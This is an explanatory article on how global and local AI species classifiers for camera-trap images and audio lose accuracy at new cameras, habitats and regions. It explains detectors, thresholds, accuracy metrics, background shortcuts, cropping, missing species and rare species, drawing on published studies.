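# Global and local AI models for identifying wildlife: why accuracy drops in new regions and how to test for it

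## What global and local species classifiers are

A species classifier is an AI model that assigns a species name, or a broader label such as "deer", to a photograph or sound clip. Ecologists use these models to process data from camera traps, which are unattended cameras triggered by heat, motion or a timer, and from acoustic recorders, which record on a schedule for weeks or months in the field. They use the labels to estimate where an animal lives, when it is active and whether its numbers are falling. Global classifiers are trained on images from around the world, and local ones on images from one country or a single reserve. Both kinds can score well on data that resemble their training data and then misidentify animals elsewhere.

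### Too much data to review by hand

According to Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, a single mid-sized British deployment produces tens of thousands of images a month. *CamAgent* (2026), a study of automated camera-trap analysis, uses 1,376,017 files that cameras in Northeast China Tiger and Leopard National Park recorded over 20 months. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) describes a smaller project that has run only 20 to 35 cameras since 2021 but holds about a million photos and videos. Many frames show no animal because moving vegetation also triggers the cameras, and someone has to open each empty frame to find that out.

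Audio recordings accumulate even faster. Ruff and Lesmeister (2025), in *pycnet-audio*, estimate that even modest recording projects produce around 100,000 hours of audio, which would take one person more than eleven years to hear, listening day and night. Cretois (2025) describes TABMON, a network of 108 continuous recorders across Norway, the Netherlands, France and Spain, which together add 2,592 hours a day when all are running.

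Automation shortens the review of images and recordings but doesn't eliminate it. For one 40-day survey of moor macaques, *Continuous Audio‐Visual Sensor Monitoring Is More Effective Than Human Observers* estimates that going through the camera images takes 8 hours by hand and 3 hours with software and a human checker. For the sound recordings, it estimates 40 hours by hand and 16 with software and a checker.

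### From a photograph to a species name

Most camera-trap software now uses two models, first a detector and then a classifier. The detector draws a box around each animal in the frame and gives it a confidence value between 0 and 1, without naming the species. The usual choice is MegaDetector, an open model that also marks people and vehicles. People can skip frames with no confident box. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes an early trial in which a general detector processed 4.8 million images from Idaho's wildlife agency. The project owner there estimated that it saved people from reviewing about 80% of them. The detector also performed very well on Idaho's snow scenes, though its training data included no snowy camera-trap images. Detecting animals seems to transfer to new places much more easily than identifying their species, which is a good reason to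 keep the two steps separate. Projects can then share one detector and each choose their own classifier.

Next the software cuts the animal out of the photograph, so the classifier receives little of the scenery. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, widens each box on every side by 20% of its longer side and makes it square before cutting. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, found that classifying crops instead of whole images raised macro-F1, a score that gives every species equal weight, by around 25%.

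The classifier scores every entry on its label list, which is the fixed set of species and groups it can return. In a typical image classifier, these scores add up to 1. If an animal is missing from the list, the classifier still scores every entry, even though none of them is correct.

The classifier then keeps the top-scoring label only if its score reaches a threshold. In DeepFaune, a European classifier, the user sets this threshold, and any image that scores below it is labelled "undefined" and goes to a person. Fergus notes that the default in the latest DeepFaune release is 0.5 in the example script and 0.8 in the graphical interface, so two people using the same model on the same photographs can end up with quite different sets of undefined images. SpeciesNet, Google's global classifier, falls back to a coarser label, such as a family or an order, when no species scores high enough.

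Sharma and Zhao (2026), in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, ran the whole sequence on 13 images from one December day in Queensland's Wet Tropics, most of them of feral pigs. In eight images, "wild boar", which is the same species, scored between 0.66 and 0.99, and SpeciesNet returned it as the final label. In a ninth it scored 0.62, and SpeciesNet returned only the pig family. In a tenth it scored 0.40, and SpeciesNet returned only the order Artiodactyla, the even-toed hoofed mammals. The top guess for another image was the large-antlered muntjac, a deer from Indochina, at 0.21, and the final label was "artiodactyla order". For another it was domestic dog at 0.44, and the final label was "mammal". The remaining image scored 0.72 for "blank" and received no identification. Thirteen images are far too few to measure accuracy, but they show how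 the threshold works, since a score of 0.66 was enough for a species name and 0.62 was not.

The standard script for Google's *SpeciesNet* classifies only the most confident detection in each image, so identifying a second species in the same frame requires a different script.

Sound classifiers usually don't use a separate detector. Software cuts the recording into short windows and turns each into a spectrogram, a picture of pitch against time, so the models have much in common with those for photographs. TABMON runs BirdNET, a bird sound classifier, on 3-second segments, and BirdNET scores each species between 0 and 1 for each segment.

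### From global models to single cameras

Classifiers differ in how much of the world their training data and label lists cover. SpeciesNet is a global classifier. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that it has 2,498 labels and was trained on more than 65 million images from users of the Wildlife Insights platform and from public collections. The labels are mostly mammals, birds and reptiles, with some broader groups and a few entries such as "blank" and "vehicle".

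BioCLIP 2 is a different kind of global model. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained it on 214 million images of 952,257 taxa, including plants and fungi. Only 617,800 of those images, about 0.3%, are identifiable as camera-trap photographs. Most of the images are citizen-science pictures or museum specimens. The model has no label list of its own, so the user supplies the names of the species expected at a site. The model converts each name and each image into a list of numbers, then selects the name whose numbers are closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the model has had no local training.

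BirdNET and Perch 2.0 are global sound models. BirdNET version 2.4 has 6,522 classes, and Perch 2.0 covers over 14,500 species (*Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, 2025). Ruff and Lesmeister work with PNW-Cnet, a regional model for about 80 species in Pacific Northwest forests.

DeepFaune is a classifier for wildlife in Europe. *A collaborative project combining millions of images and artificial intelligence*, the project's home page, lists 43 classes and a collection of over a million annotated pictures from partners in France. Some classes combine several species. For example, DeepFaune labels every squirrel "squirrel", which is of little help in Britain, where the red squirrel is legally protected and the grey is invasive.

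Fergus built DeepFaune-UK, a regional model, to fill that gap. He replaced the layer of DeepFaune's classifier that holds its European labels with one for 28 British classes, then trained the resulting model on 42,719 crops. It has separate classes for red and grey squirrels, and for male and female capercaillie. Google also lists regional versions of SpeciesNet for 13 taxa in Hawaii, 121 taxa in Australia's Wet Tropics and 212 categories in the state of Victoria, and one for downward-facing cameras that photograph small animals in Ohio.

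The most local classifiers are each made for a single camera. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) made one for each of 546 camera traps. They started each model from BioCLIP 2, updated it with that camera's labelled images as these accumulated, and tested every update on the images that came next.

Local models are usually built from a larger model. The first version of DeepFaune-UK started from DeepFaune, which in turn started from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta. This requires open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for others to download. Users can then run the model on an ordinary computer and keep their photographs there. Birch and Morris report that SpeciesNet processes about 30,000 images a day on a standard laptop. Users can also replace the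 label list, fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller local dataset, and share the result.

A model's licence determines how people may use it. SpeciesNet is released under Apache 2.0 and BioCLIP 2 under the MIT licence, both of which permit commercial use. Chamaille-Jammes and Miele, who lead DeepFaune, distribute its weights under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. Fergus and colleagues allow only non-commercial use of their British detector. Developers can also release a model's weights without its training images, so a user may be able to run and change the model without being able to check what it learned from.

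### Four kinds of domain shift

Domain shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The term covers four separate problems.

Accuracy can drop when the surroundings change. A fixed camera photographs the same few trees for months, so a classifier can learn to associate a species with that background or lighting as well as with the animal's appearance. For example, if every badger in the training images walks past the same mossy log, the score for "badger" can drop at a new camera on a chalk bank with no log, even though the badger looks the same.

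A model's label list can lack a species that lives in the new region. SpeciesNet's 2,498 labels do not include the musky rat-kangaroo, a small marsupial of the Queensland rainforest. The original model can only give it a wrong label or a broader one, so the Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained a version with local species added.

A species on a classifier's list can look or sound different from one region to another. Mountain hares in Scotland turn white in winter, while those in Ireland mostly stay brown. A classifier trained only on Scottish winter photographs of the species has no examples of brown mountain hares in January. Birds with regional song dialects pose the same problem for sound models.

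Species frequencies can differ between regions even when each species looks the same. In much of England nearly every squirrel is grey, so a classifier trained on images from there will usually be right if it labels a blurred squirrel "grey squirrel", but that label is always wrong on an island that grey squirrels never reached.

A move to another country tends to bring all four at once, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show which one caused it. Backgrounds and species frequencies can also change at cameras that stay in place. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's images into intervals of about a month and found pronounced changes in both from one interval to the next.

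### What the accuracy figures mean

Published scores for these models use several measures, which can give very different scores for the same results. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 images from a British wood. Each row covers the images that actually show one species, and each column covers the images the classifier gave one name.

| True species | Named grey squirrel | Named red squirrel | Named pine marten | Total |
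| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey squirrel | 882 | 16 | 2 | 900 |
| Red squirrel | 28 | 48 | 4 | 80 |
| Pine marten | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 920 | 64 | 16 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier names correctly. Here that is 882 + 48 + 10 = 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. This is only four percentage points higher than the 90% a program would reach by answering "grey squirrel" every time.

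Recall is the share of a species' true appearances that the classifier identifies correctly, so it is calculated along a row. It is 882/900, or 98%, for grey squirrels, 48/80, or 60%, for red squirrels, and 10/20, or 50%, for pine martens. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of these recalls, about 69%. The program that always answers "grey squirrel" has a balanced accuracy of 33%.

Precision is the share of a classifier's identifications of a species that are right, calculated down a column of the table. Of the 64 images named red squirrel, 48 show one, so precision is 75%. It is 62.5% (10/16) for pine martens and about 96% (882/920) for grey squirrels. A higher threshold usually raises precision because it removes doubtful answers, but it can only lower recall or leave it unchanged.

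F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either of them is low. It is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67 for red squirrels, 0.56 for pine martens and 0.97 for grey squirrels. Macro-F1 is the average of the three, 0.73. It gives the 20 marten images as much weight as the 900 grey squirrel images, which suits conservation work, where the rare animal is often the reason for the survey. However, adding or removing a few marten images can change it considerably.

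SpeciesNet's numbers need the same care. Birch and Morris report that, on camera-trap projects Google kept out of training, the system found 99.4% of the images with animals, gave a species-level name 83% of the time, and was right in 94.5% of those cases. So about 78 in 100 animals got the correct species name (83% × 94.5%), and the rest got a broader label or a wrong one. These figures are also averages over images, like the 94% for the British wood, so a species with few photographs could be misidentified nearly every time and hardly change them.

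## Models that learn the scenery: accuracy at new cameras and in new habitats

Classifiers come to associate a species with a fixed camera's background because training adjusts their parameters to reduce errors on labelled images, and anything in the picture that predicts the label helps. Suppose a camera overlooks a creek, and 800 of its 1,000 animal photographs show raccoons. A classifier that recognises the creek and labels the photograph "raccoon" is right for 80% of them without having learned anything about raccoons. The creek is also easier to learn, because it fills most of the frame and hardly changes, while the raccoon is small, often blurred and rarely in the same pose twice.

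At a new camera with no creek, this shortcut stops working. Researchers often miss the problem because they set aside a random share of the images for testing, and the creek is in those images too. The drop in accuracy appears only when they test on cameras that were kept out of training.

### The 2018 experiment on twenty cameras

Beery, van Horn and Perona made the problem widely known with an experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They used 57,868 images covering 15 animal classes, taken at 20 randomly chosen camera locations in the American Southwest. They kept to one region so that the plants and animals would be much the same everywhere and mainly the view would change. Ten locations supplied training images from even-numbered days and a test set from odd-numbered days. Nine others supplied a second test set of 23,275 images, and the last was used to decide when to stop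 training. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and species to the comparison.

Beery and colleagues' classifier, working on whole images, misidentified the species in 19.06% of the animal images from familiar cameras and 41.04% of those from new ones. When they trained it on crops, using boxes that people had drawn around the animals, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar cameras and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping removed about half of the errors in both places, but a new camera still more than doubled the error rate. The cameras took up to five frames per trigger. Even when a sequence counted as correct if the classifier got any one frame right, the error was 5.52% at familiar cameras and 12.06% at new ones.

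Beery and colleagues thought a different mix of species at the new cameras was unlikely to explain the drop, because the overall proportions were similar in the two test sets. The proportions differed much more between individual cameras, which allows a model to predict a label from the scenery.

The classifier made some of its errors at new cameras with high confidence. In one sequence it labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three frames, with a mean confidence of 0.82, which would pass even a strict threshold of 0.8. Beery and colleagues also estimated, from lines fitted to the results for each species, that about 500 training images of a species gave the same error at familiar cameras as 10,000 gave at new ones. The lines fit the points loosely (an average r² of 0.26), so the twentyfold difference is only a rough guide.

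Their network, Inception-v3, is old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, trained nine networks on whole images from the same dataset. All nine were less accurate at the new location, by 23 to 51 percentage points. ResNeXt-50 had the highest accuracy at familiar cameras, 86.8%, and the lowest at the new one, 35.8%, so choosing a network by its accuracy at familiar cameras would have meant picking the worst one for the new site. The exact sizes of these drops are not very reliable, because the new-location figures come from the validation part of the dataset, which contains only one unfamiliar camera.

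### Alberta's parks and Borneo's logged forests

Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, tested six networks on a dataset of the size that a small research group might collect. It had 47,279 images from 36 locations in Alberta, which Parks Canada staff had labelled with 55 classes. When Schneider and colleagues trained on a random 90% of the images and tested on the rest, the best network's highest-scoring label was correct for 95.6% of the test images (its top-1 accuracy). When they instead held out a fifth of the locations in each of five runs, the same network averaged 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The other five networks scored between 63.5% and 68.5% at new locations.

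Scenery probably doesn't account for the whole 27-point gap. The cameras took five frames one second apart, and the random split assigned images individually, so many test images had near-copies in the training set. That makes 95.6% too high an estimate even for a camera that never moves. Accuracy at new locations may also be lower because some species, such as Canada geese, appeared only at particular locations, and holding those out could leave the network with no examples of the species. Still, a park that moves a camera to another valley can face both unfamiliar scenery and species missing from the training set, and with a training set like this one it should expect accuracy nearer 70% than 95%.

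More varied training data seems to help. Tabak and colleagues trained a network on 3.7 million North American images and got 81.8% accuracy at one unseen location, a smaller drop than Schneider and colleagues found. Schneider and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of backgrounds in Tabak and colleagues' training set, and to their testing only one new location.

Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*. Their images come from Malaysian Borneo, where past logging has left forest in every condition from undisturbed to open ground. Earlier fieldwork had graded disturbance at the camera locations on a five-step scale. They kept all ten frames of each burst on the same side of the split, which avoids the near-copies in the Alberta test. The mean F1 was 0.32 for new cameras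 at a disturbance level that was in the training data, and 0.27 for disturbance levels that weren't. Since the difference is small, most of the drop in performance seems to come from changing the camera, with a little more from changing the type of forest.

Norman and colleagues then trained on several disturbance levels while keeping the total number of training images constant. Mean F1 on unseen levels rose to 0.41, which is still poor, so the gain came from variety, not extra images. They warn that a classifier trained in pristine forest could lose accuracy as the forest degrades, and that ecologists could then draw wrong conclusions about the animals.

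Accuracy can also drop at cameras that haven't moved. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 studies of AI for camera traps, includes a test by Moallem and colleagues at watering fountains in Texas. Their classifier decided only whether an image contained an animal. On 2017 images, it found 87% of the animals and correctly rejected 96% of the images without one. On 2019 images from the same sites, these figures fell to 81.4% and 77.7%. Much of the decline came from false alarms, as one would expect if the vegetation had changed but the animals hadn't.

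### Cropping, cutting out and pasting

If background is the problem, cropping images to the detector's box should help, because it removes most of the background. In Borneo, cropping with MegaDetector raised the mean F1 from 0.47 to 0.77 overall, and to 0.73 on disturbance levels that were absent from training. In *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019), crops also gave significantly better results than full images, probably because they focused the classifier on the animal's markings.

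Cropping also preserves detail in the animal, which makes these gains hard to interpret. Most classifiers shrink their input to a small square, often 224 pixels wide. An animal 200 pixels wide in a frame 2,048 pixels wide is about 22 pixels wide after shrinking, too small to show a coat pattern. Cropping first would therefore raise accuracy even for a classifier that had learned nothing about scenery. The gain of around 25% in macro-F1 from cropping in *To crop or not to crop* could come from either effect.

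*Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) helps separate the effect of image detail from the other effects of cropping. Its networks look for signs of leprosy in camera-trap images rather than naming species. Using whole frames at 896 pixels instead of 224 modestly improved two of the three networks, but crops beat whole frames at every resolution tested for all three. At least for this task, then, detail alone doesn't explain the advantage of cropping.

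A crop still contains some background around the animal's legs and back. Vyskočil and Picek removed this too, using the Segment Anything Model, a general tool that traces an object's outline. They compared the three kinds of input on Beery and colleagues' dataset, again with a single new camera. The table gives the percentage of images named correctly.

| Network | Input | Familiar cameras | New camera | Gap |
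| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEiT | Whole image | 84.4 | 54.4 | 30.0 |
| BEiT | Crop | 89.6 | 75.2 | 14.4 |
| BEiT | Animal cut out | 87.3 | 70.8 | 16.5 |
| BEiTV2 | Whole image | 85.9 | 53.0 | 32.9 |
| BEiTV2 | Crop | 90.1 | 75.0 | 15.1 |
| BEiTV2 | Animal cut out | 89.2 | 75.5 | 13.7 |
| EfficientViT-L3 | Whole image | 83.5 | 60.4 | 23.1 |
| EfficientViT-L3 | Crop | 87.2 | 76.9 | 10.3 |
| EfficientViT-L3 | Animal cut out | 85.5 | 74.2 | 11.3 |

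Cropping roughly halves the gap for all three networks. Removing all of the background doesn't consistently reduce the gap further, and it usually lowers accuracy a little. The outlining tool works poorly on infrared images and small animals, so it may remove part of the animal along with the leaves. But if only the background differed at a new camera, removing it should have closed more of the gap.

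Another approach keeps the background but breaks its link with the species. Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, cut animals out of photographs from the Serengeti and pasted them at random onto empty frames. They trained one model on up to 500 real images per species and another on the same images plus an equal number of pasted ones. They then tested both at locations that had supplied no real training photographs of animals, repeating the experiment ten times with different locations. The pasted images raised mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a model identifies species and places boxes around animals, by 0.0156. This was a relative gain of 8% ± 2%, which implies a score of only about 0.2 without the pasted images.

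The empty frames came from the test locations, so the model had already trained on the scenery of the "new" cameras, though not on animals photographed there. We therefore can't tell from this result how it would do at a camera whose view was wholly unfamiliar. This may not matter much in practice, since any working camera soon produces plenty of empty frames. A more serious limit is that Mesnage and colleagues didn't compare pasting with adding more images by other means, so they couldn't say how much of the gain comes from the varied backgrounds.

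Eight species or groups, 17% of the total, did substantially worse with pasting, including elephants, hippopotamuses and striped hyenas. All but the elephant are active at night or at dusk to some degree, and the method could paste a night-time hyena into a daytime scene. Mesnage and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one cause, but note that other nocturnal species, such as the aardvark, improved. Pasting also made results worse when there were only four or eight real images per species. The team had to check the cut-outs by hand and rejected 1,650 of 5,235.

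### The animals that the detector misses

Accuracy measured on cropped images doesn't count animals that the detector misses, because they never reach the classifier. In Borneo, most of the animals that MegaDetector missed were entering or leaving the frame, with only a leg or a tail in view. Norman and colleagues left images of missed animals out of their main comparison so that cropped and whole images had the same test, so the F1 of 0.77 covers only animals that MegaDetector found.

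Vyskočil and Picek measured the effect on a test set that included empty frames. When they treated every image without a detection as empty, the three networks' accuracy was between 49.1% and 50.1%. When they instead passed those images whole to a second classifier, which they had also trained to recognise empty scenes, accuracy was between 67.2% and 68.2%. The second classifier's input includes the full background, so it may also rely on the scenery, but only for the images where the detector found nothing.

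### What changes besides the scenery

Recent work suggests that background accounts for much of the accuracy drop at new cameras, and that the rest has several causes. *Is conservation AI ready*, a November 2026 study of automated identification in Colombia, lists infrared illumination, camera placement, animal posture and partly hidden animals, along with vegetation, as things that can change while the species stays the same. Alsini's review includes several relevant studies.

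Krivek and colleagues built a system that identifies bats at their winter roosts, and it was 99.3% accurate at the sites that supplied its training images. At other sites, it was 96.7% to 98.2% accurate when the camera was less than three metres from the bats and at an angle below 45 degrees, as in training. With other placements, accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 90.8%, so a change in camera position could reduce accuracy much more than a change of site.

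The appearance of the animal can also matter more than the setting. Bak and colleagues tested two existing video classifiers on deer and pigs on the tropical island of Guam. One was trained in temperate forests on species including roe deer and wild boar, which look similar to Guam's deer and pigs, and its accuracy was 78.2% to 84.2%. The other was trained in African forests, where the background is much more similar to Guam's, but its accuracy on the same videos was only 39.3% to 67.4%.

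Broader training data partly reduces all of these differences, because no single view or camera angle then predicts a species very well. An early version of DeepFaune, a 26-class European classifier, had a balanced accuracy of 97.3% in validation and correctly classified 93.6% of 213,059 images from unseen sites. The two measures aren't identical, but the drop is far smaller than the one in Alberta. The drop wasn't uniform, however, and only 45% of the images that the model labelled "ibex" showed one.

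In the studies Alsini compares, accuracy falls by between about six and nearly seventy points outside the training data. The largest drop came when a model trained on African images was tested on American ones, which would have contained new species as well as new scenery, so it is weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds alone.

### Finding an animal transfers better than naming it

Beery and colleagues also trained detectors on their twenty-camera dataset. Mean average precision was about 77% at familiar cameras and 71% at new ones. When they used the most confident frame from each sequence, it was about 85% at both. The detectors and classifiers trained on the same ten locations, so some of the difference between their results must come from the task. A detector only has to tell animals from their surroundings, and it can use features that species such as bobcats and coyotes share,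 while a classifier has to tell a bobcat from a domestic cat, often from a few blurred pixels.

MegaDetector also has the advantage of training images from all over the world. In a case from Alsini's review, a combined detector and classifier trained at one temperate forest location had an accuracy of 0.96 there but 0.47 in semi-arid heathland, no better than guessing. At the same heathland sites, MegaDetector had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98.

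In *Use of object detection in camera trap image identification*, Fennell, Beirne and Burton (2022) checked MegaDetector against 159,272 images that people had labelled, from 36 cameras in Cathedral Provincial Park in British Columbia. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it had 99% precision and 95% recall for people, and 82% precision and 92% recall for animals. This is good for a model with no training at the site, but MegaDetector still missed about 1,500 of the 19,120 images with animals and marked nearly 4,000 others as containing an animal when people had found none.

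In Bavaria, Mitterwallner and colleagues ran MegaDetector on 352,426 images from 159 cameras in three regions, again without local training. Alsini reports an accuracy of 96.0% for animals and 93.8% for people. Daily detections correlated almost perfectly with manual counts (0.996). In one region, though, accuracy for people ranged from 52% to 97.9% between sites, so a high average can hide sites where the detector performs poorly.

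Scenery can fool a detector too. In Idaho, the early detector in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* mistook rocks and branches for animals, and its average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 between regions of the state. The fix relied on the camera staying still. A box that appears in the same position for many frames in a row is probably a rock, and software can delete it.

### Where MegaDetector fails

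Alsini's table also lists three projects in which MegaDetector did badly. Leorna and Brinkman tested it on 6,224 images from 20 sites in the Arctic tundra, some from motion-triggered cameras and some from time-lapse cameras, which take a picture at fixed intervals. It labelled about 95% of the motion-triggered images correctly but only 55.7% to 61.6% of the time-lapse images. The smallest animal it found was 60 pixels across and the most distant was 222 metres away, while people looking at the same images found animals as small as 4 pixels and as far away as 2,551 metres.

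Sanderson and colleagues photographed birds on two freshwater lakes. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, MegaDetector found 54.6% of the bird images, but only 2.5% of the images it flagged were correct. At a threshold of 0.8, it found 8.9% of the bird images. No setting gave a usable result, and the researchers checked all 142,801 images by hand.

Miller and colleagues searched for snakes in about 1.47 million images from 42 cameras in the Everglades. MegaDetector removed 94.5% of the blank images, but it found only 17.1% of the images with snakes, compared with 96.2% of those with people. About six in every thousand images it flagged contained a snake.

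All three failures involve time-lapse images, and two of these projects had little choice. An ordinary camera trap's sensor responds to differences in surface temperature, so a cold-blooded snake can pass without setting it off, and motion triggering was unusable on the lakes. Triggered cameras tend to photograph close animals, since an animal has to be near enough to set off the sensor. Time-lapse cameras also record the caribou on the far hillside or the duck at the other end of the lake. The Arctic result is the most informative of the three because both kinds of image came from the same place. The detector worked in unfamiliar tundra but failed on animals that were small in the frame.

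Time-lapse also produces far more empty frames, which alone can greatly reduce precision. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images contain an animal and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of the empty ones. Even if it flags all 100 images with animals, it also flags 999 empty frames, so its precision is about 9%.

Snakes add a further difficulty because MegaDetector's training data included only a few thousand pictures of them, taken from the internet. For species longer than 66 centimetres, the detector found about as many separate snake visits as people did, although it missed many individual frames. It largely missed smaller species. When Miller and colleagues trained it further on images from their own cameras, false alarms rose about tenfold.

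## Species the model was never taught, or saw too rarely

MegaDetector missed snakes partly because its training data contained few of them. Classifiers also do poorly on rarely photographed species. They do even worse on species missing from their label lists, because every label they can assign is wrong.

### How a missing species gets a confident name

A classifier's scores usually add up to 1 because they come from a formula called softmax. The network first calculates a raw score, which can be positive or negative, for every label on its list. For a label with raw score z, softmax divides e^z, where e is about 2.718, by the sum of e^z over all the labels.

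Reeves' muntjac, a small deer from East Asia, now lives wild in Britain, and DeepFaune has no label for it. The table uses invented raw scores to show how a classifier with only four labels could handle a photograph of a muntjac.

| Label | Raw score z | e^z | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roe deer | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.84 |
| Fallow deer | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| Red fox | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
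| Badger | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 64.6 | 1.00 |

"Roe deer" scores 0.84, which would pass even a threshold of 0.8, but this only means that the roe deer label fits the photograph much better than the other three do. If every raw score were 3 lower, each e^z would shrink by the same factor, about 20, and the final scores would not change. A photograph that barely resembles any listed animal can therefore score as high as a clear picture of a roe deer. If the list included muntjac with a raw score of 6, muntjac would score 0.86 and roe deer would drop to 0.12.

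Thresholds work best when the missing species resembles several listed ones about equally, because those labels then split the score, and worst when it has one close look-alike. Some methods for open-set recognition, which means flagging animals that aren't on the list, use information that softmax discards, for example by checking whether the highest raw score is unusually low. That check might catch an armadillo in a European survey, but it is less likely to catch a muntjac, which may well get a high raw score for roe deer.

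Adding the missing label doesn't always solve the problem. Fergus gave DeepFaune-UK a muntjac class. On his British test images, the first of the two versions he compared used the label 91 times, wrongly each time, and missed all three photographs of a real muntjac. Those three photographs came from one sequence and are too few to estimate recall, but the 91 false records show that adding a label can also introduce new errors.

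### Animals that always score zero

When a model's list of categories leaves out some animals, its accuracy tends to be very high for some animals and zero for others. In *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection*, Haider (2025) tested a network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a general picture collection. The test used ten photographs of each of 90 kinds of animal. Haider matched the ImageNet categories to these kinds by hand, so that "brown bear" and "American black bear" both counted as "bear".

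The network correctly identified the animal in 62% of the photographs. It scored 90% or more on 48 animals, zero on 26, and in between on the other 16. The 26 included deer, bats, horses, raccoons and hedgehogs. Haider notes that ImageNet has no category for some of them, such as bats and deer, so better photographs could not have helped. The network labelled one bat "hummingbird" and one beetle "honeycomb".

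The photographs came from a general online collection that also includes lobsters and jellyfish, so the 62% is not an estimate of accuracy on camera-trap images. Haider also reports a macro-F1 of 0.28, which is hard to reconcile with 48 nearly perfect results unless the average includes labels that never occur in the test.

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of species to choose from, so it could in principle name any species. *Is conservation AI ready* tested this with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species known from Colombia, taken from the citizen-science site iNaturalist. The prompt named the country and required a family, genus and species for every photograph, so the model, like a classifier, always had to choose an answer.

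GPT-5.2 named the right species in 9.5% of the photographs. Accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals, 4.5% for birds, 4.0% for fish and 2.6% for amphibians. The sample was as likely to include obscure genera as familiar ones, so accuracy on an ordinary set of Colombian sightings would probably be higher. The model's confidence ratings gave some warning of its errors, as only 154 answers were rated high.

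The study began with a camera-trap record from northern Colombia. ChatGPT identified a small mammal as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a raccoon relative found from southern Mexico to Panama, although the prompt specified Colombia. An expert identified it as *Metachirus myosuros*, an opossum.

### Species with too few photographs

A species can be on the model's list and still have too few training images. In the Alberta test by Schneider and colleagues, which Fergus summarises, classes with more than 1,000 training images had an average recall of 0.971 (standard deviation 0.014), while classes with fewer than 500 averaged 0.750 (standard deviation 0.329). The large spread matters as much as the lower average, because the network recognised some rare species about as well as common ones but missed others most of the time, and a park could not have known in advance which ones it would miss.

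One likely reason models misidentify rare species is that a few hundred images of a rare animal often come from one or two cameras, perhaps from a handful of visits. The images then show few poses and backgrounds, so the network can easily learn the wrong features. Rare species also contribute little to the total error that training is designed to reduce.

In Colombia, GPT-5.2's accuracy likewise stayed low for species with few public photographs on iNaturalist and rose mainly once a species had hundreds or thousands. Models from Anthropic and Google gave similar results. iNaturalist counts are only a stand-in for the models' training data, which their developers don't disclose. The study also uses fitted curves to estimate accuracy for species with few photographs, but these give more weight to answers the model rated as confident. For mammals the estimate is 41%, well above the plain average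 of 17.2% for all mammals, so the raw percentages are easier to interpret.

Newly described species pose a further problem because their older photographs are labeled with another name. Taxonomists described the porcupine *Coendou vossi* in 2025, after revising a group of similar species. When the Colombian project photographed one, ChatGPT identified it by the old name, which public sources still use. More photographs with the old label would make this error more likely.

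### Where the photographs and the studies come from

The places with the most species don't have the most studies. Alsini counted the regions that supplied images to the 201 studies in the review. Europe appears in 75, Africa in 50, North America in 41, Asia in 35, Australia and Oceania in 23, and Latin America in 10, with some studies counted in more than one region. The African figure overstates the variety of places studied, because 23 of the 50 studies use Snapshot Serengeti, a single collection from Tanzania, or datasets derived from it.

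Alsini searched one database for English-language work and reviewed only journal articles, so papers in Spanish and Portuguese are missing. This probably lowers the Latin American count but is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Alsini notes that separate inventories of camera-trap projects show the same pattern. The studies also lean heavily towards mammals, which 111 cover, compared with 38 for birds, 17 for insects or other invertebrates, and 10 for reptiles or amphibians.

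The number of studies is only a rough guide to the number of training images, since one project can contribute millions. Developers usually describe their training data by source, so the comparison has to go model by model:

| Model | Training data | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLWIC2 | 3 million images | 18 studies in ten US states |
| DeepFaune | Over 1 million images | Partners in France |
| Zamba, African model | 250,000 videos | Africa |
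| Zamba, European model | About 13,000 further videos | Germany |

None of these four collections includes Latin America or tropical Asia. SpeciesNet's 65 million images cover far more of the world, but the total doesn't show how many images come from each region or how many species appear in only a few of them.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on where the images come from. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, which introduced MLWIC2 in 2020, reports that its 58-species model was 96.8% accurate on data like its training set, but between 36% and 91% accurate on datasets from elsewhere. The 91% was for Canada, which shares many of its mammals with the northern United States.

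Photographs from the web can fill some gaps, and insect researchers rely on them heavily because few camera-trap images of insects have labels. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) proposes training a classifier on the many labelled photographs taken by people, then using it on images from camera traps that attract moths with ultraviolet light. People usually photograph insects close up with good cameras, while the traps often use cheap webcams at a fixed distance, so a small moth may cover very few pixels. The light also attracts other insects, so a first model has to separate moths from everything else before a second one names the species, which removes many of the animals that the second model has no label for.

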